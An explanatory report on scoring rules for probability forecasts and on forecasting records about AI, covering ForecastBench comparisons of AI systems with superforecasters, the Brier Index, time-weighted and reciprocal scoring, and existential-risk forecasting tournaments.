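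Even a calibrated forecaster's curve will deviate from the diagonal by chance, especially when there are few questions. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore draw bands around the diagonal to show how much variation to expect.

They also recommend plotting the average loss at every decision threshold, because different proper scores can rank the same forecasters differently. In a solar flare forecasting contest, the Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. But the Korean agency's log score was infinitely bad, because it had given zero probability to something that happened. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had lower losses than the Korean agency at every threshold, so it was better under any proper score.

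### Metaculus's record on AI questions

In 2023, Metaculus reviewed its resolved questions about AI, partly in response to a claim that its forecasts were "near chance". The review covered 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 about numbers or dates. Metaculus rescaled the range of each question in the second group to run from 0 to 1, which makes the CRPS roughly comparable to a Brier score.

| Forecast | Brier score, 64 questions | CRPS, 88 questions |
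|---|---|---|
| Community forecast | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed forecast | 0.250 | 0.172 |

The uninformed forecast was 50% for yes-or-no questions and a uniform distribution for the others. The Metaculus Prediction, a second combined forecast, gave more weight to people with good records and extremized the result. It did better than the community forecast on yes-or-no questions but slightly worse on numbers and dates. In the comments on the review, Metaculus explained that the community was overconfident on its worst numerical questions and that extremizing made this worse.

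Metaculus found less than a 0.1% chance that luck in the selection of questions could explain the community's lead over the uniform forecast.

The yes-or-no results are harder to interpret. Metaculus simulated outcomes assuming the community's probabilities were exactly right, and the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the questions may have been hard. But 50% is also an easy forecast to beat. In Sevilla's larger sample of Metaculus questions on all subjects, always forecasting 36% would have scored 0.230. The review covers only questions that had resolved by 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

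### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

ForecastBench is a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute that ranks AI systems against superforecasters. Half of its questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, and the other half are generated automatically from datasets such as stock prices and records of protests. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

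The human scores come from July 2024. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) recruited 39 superforecasters and gave each 20 questions from a set of 200. They worked alone for about the first half of a nine-day period, and could then see and discuss each other's forecasts. Each question received about eight forecasts on average, and the benchmark uses the median. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the general public and 0.122 for the best AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

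New AI systems answer new questions, so raw Brier scores no longer allow a fair comparison with older systems. In 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* introduced an adjustment for question difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. As with the Peer score, this subtraction keeps the score proper.

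Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty from other forecasters' scores. It treats each score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and another for the question. Suppose the superforecasters beat model A by 0.03 on the 2024 questions, and model B later beats model A by 0.02 on new ones. The method would put B 0.01 behind the superforecasters, even though B and the superforecasters never answered the same question. This estimate assumes that A's ability stayed the same and that the gaps don't depend on the type of question. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings become less certain as the overlap in questions shrinks.

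### The Brier Index

In early 2026, ForecastBench began to report its results as a Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

A forecaster who always says 50% gets an index of 50%, and one with perfect foresight gets 100%. When Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, the superforecasters scored 70.6% and the best AI systems scored 67.9%. These figures are not the percentages of questions they got right.

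The three authors first wrote that the index was strictly proper because it always ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. They withdrew the claim on March 5, 2026, after two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti, objected. An honest report gives the best expected Brier score, but the index uses a square root, and the expected value of a square root is not the square root of the expected value. On a single question, forecasters can therefore improve their expected index by overstating their certainty, but this incentive weakens as the number of independent questions grows. Kučinskas and colleagues found that with ten questions the best report was already very close to the honest one.

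The mistake did not affect the rankings because ForecastBench averages the Brier scores first and then takes the square root. Taking the root of each question's score before averaging could have changed them. Suppose one forecaster misses by 0.3 on two questions, while another misses by 0 and 0.5. The first has the better average Brier score, 0.09 against 0.125, but the second has the smaller average miss, 0.25 against 0.3.

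The new scale changed a forecast of when AI models would match superforecasters. A straight line through the best models' Brier scores reached the superforecasters' level in March 2027, while one through the index reached it in May 2027.

### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

Both dates turned out to be too late. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

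The institute tested each system against the hypothesis that it was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. None of these results comes close to showing a difference, but a test with limited data can miss a real one. The institute said the results were more consistent with equal accuracy than with an AI lead, and warned that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

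A week later, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing improving AI systems with a fixed set of forecasts from people who had worked largely alone and barely updated them. This fairly describes the first half of the 2024 exercise but leaves out the group stage. Good Judgment's stronger point is that its usual process is more thorough. According to its earlier critique, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, even a basic project has at least 16 superforecasters per question and lets them update as news arrives. The benchmark therefore supports a claim about parity with the 2024 median, but is much weaker evidence about superforecasters at their best.

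When there are many AI entries, one may also come out on top by luck. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* made this point months before the July announcement.

Good Judgment's other main complaint was that models might be copying market prices. ForecastBench's prompts can include the market price from ten days before the forecast is due, and Bastani and colleagues had found that some models repeated it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and 26 of its 122 matched exactly. Good Judgment said nobody had established whether the top systems were doing the same.

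*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tests this by calculating what a pure copier would score on market questions. The table shows the results for August 2026.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi's best system | 76.6% |
| Superforecasters | 75.6% |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3% |
| Copying the price shown in the prompt | 70.9% |

Copying the market price alone therefore doesn't explain Cassi's score, even if its system looked up a more recent price. Cassi may still have started from the price and improved on it, but the superforecasters saw market prices too, and some mentioned using them.

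Of the 527 forecasters Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters did significantly better when tested individually, but no forecaster did after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters' result is based on only 57 resolved market questions.

Dominus also found that the published index isn't comparable across dates. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3% in April to 75.6% in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all its market questions back to each adjusted score before taking the square root, and newer questions had raised that average.

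The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 to replace the 2024 scores. It also planned to add questions that forecasters answer with quantiles of a numerical forecast instead of a single probability. Good Judgment argued that repeating the old design would only produce another set of scores that would go out of date. It proposed an open competition in which people and AI systems update their forecasts over time, on questions chosen by government and business decision-makers.

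## Can a score reward accuracy on AI questions that take years to resolve?

The forecasting records described so far come mostly from questions that resolved within months or a few years. Many important questions about AI take decades to resolve, which makes forecasts hard to score. The reward arrives late, there may never be anyone who can observe the outcome and pay for a good forecast, and rare events give little evidence about skill.

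### Late rewards

If a forecaster values a payment in 20 years at a fixed fraction of the same payment today, the delay multiplies the score by a positive constant, so a proper score stays proper. But the delay also shrinks the reward for researching the question to the same fraction. If a week of research would add $1,000 to the expected prize in 20 years, that gain is worth about $377 today at a discount rate of 5% a year, and $149 at 10%. Someone who could earn more in that week elsewhere will enter a quick guess instead, though they still have no reason to misreport it.

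The discount also has to be the same for both outcomes. Many AI questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date, so a "yes" can come early while a "no" has to wait for the deadline. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 20% chance, and expects payment after 5 years if it happens and after 25 years if it does not. At 5% a year, the two payments are worth 0.784 and 0.295 of their face value. If the prize falls in line with the Brier score, the forecaster wants to minimise

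0.2 × 0.784(1 − r)² + 0.8 × 0.295r²,

which is lowest when r is about 40%, twice the honest report. Holding every payment until the deadline would make honesty the best strategy again, but everyone would then have to wait the full 25 years.

Score truncation, which Metaculus uses for questions that resolve early, solves only part of this problem. Suppose a Metaculus question on whether an AI system will pass some test is open from the start of 2027 to the end of 2046, and a forecaster predicts 80% on the first day and never updates. If a system passes at the end of 2031, they get a Baseline score of +68 for five years and zero for the next fifteen, an average of +17. If no system passes, they get −132, but not until 2047. Truncation doesn't change when forecasters receive their points, so an impatient forecaster still has some reason to overstate the chance of a "yes".

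### Outcomes that nobody can pay for

If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to pay the forecasters who predicted it. The payment for "yes" would be worth nothing, so the first term in the expression above would be zero and the best report would be 0%, whatever the forecaster believed.

If a question resolves after the forecaster's death, any payment comes too late to benefit them. Unless they care about their heirs or their reputation, the score gives them no reason to prefer one report to another. Other questions, such as how many lives a law would have saved if the government had passed it, never resolve because nobody can observe the answer.

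### Why rare events reveal so little

If an event's true probability is 1%, a forecaster who reports 0.1% worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.000081 and their expected log score by about 0.014. A forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 and a log penalty of 0.69 whatever happens. Underestimating a rare risk tenfold therefore hardly affects an average that also includes ordinary questions, especially under the Brier score.

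Even the log score, which Metaculus chose with rare events in mind, cannot reliably show which forecaster is more accurate about rare events when few questions have resolved. Suppose forecaster A says 1% and forecaster B says 0.1% on each of 100 independent questions, and the true probability is 1% each time. There is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case B gets the better score under any strictly proper rule. It takes about 300 questions to have a 95% chance of at least one event.

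Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, another gives 0.1%, and we initially find them equally credible. If 2050 arrives without a catastrophe, we should raise our confidence in the lower forecast from 50% to only about 53%. If the catastrophe is extinction, no score will ever count in favour of the higher forecast. A good score for giving a low probability is therefore very weak evidence that a forecaster judged the risk correctly. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) defines forecasting skill as consistently strong relative performance, assessed over many questions to reduce the role of luck. Catastrophe forecasts cannot meet that standard because nobody can observe hundreds of independent AI catastrophes.

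### Rewarding early forecasts

A Brier average that starts with a person's first forecast rewards waiting. Someone who first forecasts a year-long question in its last week gets a score based only on that week, when the answer is easiest to predict. Some researchers have filled in the missing days with the average score of the other forecasters. This still rewards waiting, because that average tends to improve as news arrives.

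Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, propose a time-weighted Brier score:

TWBS = Σ wₜBₜ / Σ wₜ,

where Bₜ is the Brier score on day t, on the 0-to-2 scale, and the weights wₜ rise over time. They recommend wₜ = t, so that an error on day 100 counts 100 times as much as an error on day 1. Their reasoning is that information accumulates, which makes late errors harder to excuse. On a yes-or-no question, each day without a forecast counts as 0.5, the score for saying 50%. They prove that the rule is strictly proper in Gneiting and Raftery's sense.

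The table applies the rule to a two-day question that resolves "yes". The four forecasts come from an earlier paper, Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann's *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (2020).

| Forecast | Plain Brier average | Time-weighted Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 75% on both days | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 75% on the second day only | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 25% on both days | 1.125 | 1.125 |
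| 25% on the second day only | 1.125 | 0.917 |

Starting early now improves a good forecaster's score and worsens a bad one's. The 2020 paper treated the harm to bad forecasters as a flaw, and prevented it by giving missing days the worst possible score, 2. The newer score of 0.5 for missing days is enough to encourage early forecasts, because nobody who reports an honest belief expects to score worse than 0.5.

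Schuler and colleagues tested the time-weighted rule on 414,168 scores from 9,694 forecasters on 498 questions in the Good Judgment Project. Scores that counted missing days ranked forecasters quite differently from the plain Brier average. The rising weights mattered much less. In a regression, the time-weighted score was almost interchangeable with a version that filled in missing days but weighted every day equally (coefficient 0.99).

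They prefer the rising weights partly because these gave teams of superforecasters the largest advantage, with a coefficient of −0.85, compared with −0.78 for equal weights and −0.56 for the plain average. This test is debatable because superforecasters may also start earlier and update more often out of keenness, and a score that rewards activity would then favour them for that reason too. In the paper's simulations, the new score lost its advantage when starting early was unrelated to skill.

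The questions in this test stayed open for 112 days on average, but the method has several weaknesses on questions that last decades. On a 20-year question, linear weights give the first five years only 6% of the total and the last five years 44%. Someone who honestly says 70% for the first five years expects to improve their final score by only 0.005 compared with not taking part. Governments and companies may need those early forecasts most. Schuler and colleagues reply that early accuracy is useful for decisions only if it comes from skill, which a forecaster shows by staying accurate.

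The proof that the time-weighted score is proper requires weights that do not depend on the outcome, but they do depend on it when a question closes early because the event has happened. In Sempere and Lawsen's two-day example, the honest first-day forecast is 75%, but the forecast with the highest expected score is 83% if open days are weighted equally and 87.5% if the weights increase linearly. The time-weighted score therefore needs truncation or something like it, and forecasters still have to wait for the result.

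### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring removes the wait by replacing the outcome with other people's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two teams that cannot communicate.
2. Each team researches the question and discusses it internally.
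3. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other team.
4. The organiser pays each forecaster more the closer they come to that median, measured by squared distance.

If forecasters expect the other team to be careful and accurate, their best guess about its median is their best guess about the truth. Honesty is therefore the best strategy under reciprocal scoring only if forecasters expect the others to be honest and well informed. This is a weaker guarantee than that of a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, under which honesty is the best strategy whatever anyone else does.

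Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger with an example in which three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The first two outcomes stop being stable if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always does the serious modelling, and everyone expects such modelling to lead to the same answer.

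The method can also reward shared error. In Karger and colleagues' model, forecasters care about the truth with weight α and about matching the others with weight π, so they report

(α × own estimate + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π).

Suppose a forecaster believes an AI catastrophe has a 10% chance but expects the others to say 2%. If they care three times as much about the prize as about the truth, they report 4%. The model assumes that everyone receives independent, unbiased information, which rules out shared error. Karger and colleagues argue that large teams help. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But a large team doesn't help when all 50 people read the same article and misjudge it in the same way.

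In the main experiment, 1,284 online participants in three randomly assigned groups forecast ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, about three and a half weeks ahead. The table shows each group's median error on a standardised scale.

| How participants could win $100 | Error of the central forecast | Error across five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |
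| Accuracy against the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to a superforecaster panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |

For the central forecast, reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring against the outcome (p = 0.40), and both did better than the random draw. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than outcome scoring across all five percentiles (p = 0.03), but that measure is hard to interpret because it isn't proper. It adds up the squared distance from each percentile to the outcome, so forecasters do best by giving the expected value for all five. A proper score weights errors differently for each percentile. For the 25th percentile, the penalty is 0.75 for each unit the forecast is too high and 0.25 for each unit it is too low.

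This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate people on short-term questions with plenty of public data, but weaker evidence that it can do so on questions where the experts may be wrong.

A second study shows shared error more clearly. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020, but the official count reached almost 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but the count had already reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. Agreement between the teams was a poor guide to accuracy. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs.

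The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's views, for long-run questions. It ran from June to October 2022 and asked 169 people about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes two groups of participants, experts in relevant fields and superforecasters with good records on short-term forecasts. The scoring gave both groups a reason to take the questions seriously, but it cannot establish which group is right about the risks.

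### Do short-run questions identify the right forecasters?

One alternative is to score people on short-run questions and trust the best of them on long-run ones. This works only if both kinds of question require the same skills, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) warns that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

The tournament allows a direct test because 38 of its 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The institute evaluated the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that later occurred. The first three are benchmark scores in mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

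| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But the experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, and there their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The experts' better forecasts on AI may therefore partly reflect general optimism about technology.

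The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Individual forecasters easily beat members of the public, but they did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

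Forecasters' accuracy on these questions did not predict their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others, so their records do not settle the disagreement about AI risk. Short-run skill may still be relevant, because the test had only 38 questions, and many were about slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. The next group of questions resolves in 2030.

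### A panel that asks every month

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collects new forecasts about AI roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on its first three surveys, which included 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

Each survey has five or six questions. Some ask for the probability of an event, and others for a single estimate or the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of a quantity. For example, the median expert's three percentiles for the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 were 9%, 18% and 28%. The panel also asked about 2025 and 2027, so forecasters can get some feedback before 2030.

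Experts receive about $167 per survey regardless of accuracy, which gives them a reason to keep taking part without waiting for results. The panel adds accuracy prizes, based on scoring rules, to encourage truthful reporting. It also awards prizes for the best written explanations, judged by people and language models, and keeps the criteria secret so that participants cannot game them.

Some questions are resolved with outside data, and others with the panel's own later answers. For example, one question asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. This resembles reciprocal scoring, except that panelists will have seen what happened by then, which should correct some of today's shared errors.

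The answers are easy to misread. The institute first reported the experts' average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. Suppose one forecaster is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", while another sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both should answer 23%, but the first sees no chance that "rapid" will be the most popular choice. The blogger titotal described the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute revised its report and the accompanying post, *Introducing LEAP*.

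In June 2026, the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported that the panel had, for the first time, repeated a question from its first survey. Repeated questions offer some evidence about forecasters before any question resolves. Forecasters who use all the information they have should not be able to predict which way they will revise their forecasts. If a forecaster's estimates on many separate questions keep moving in the same direction, the forecaster was probably too slow to respond to the evidence.
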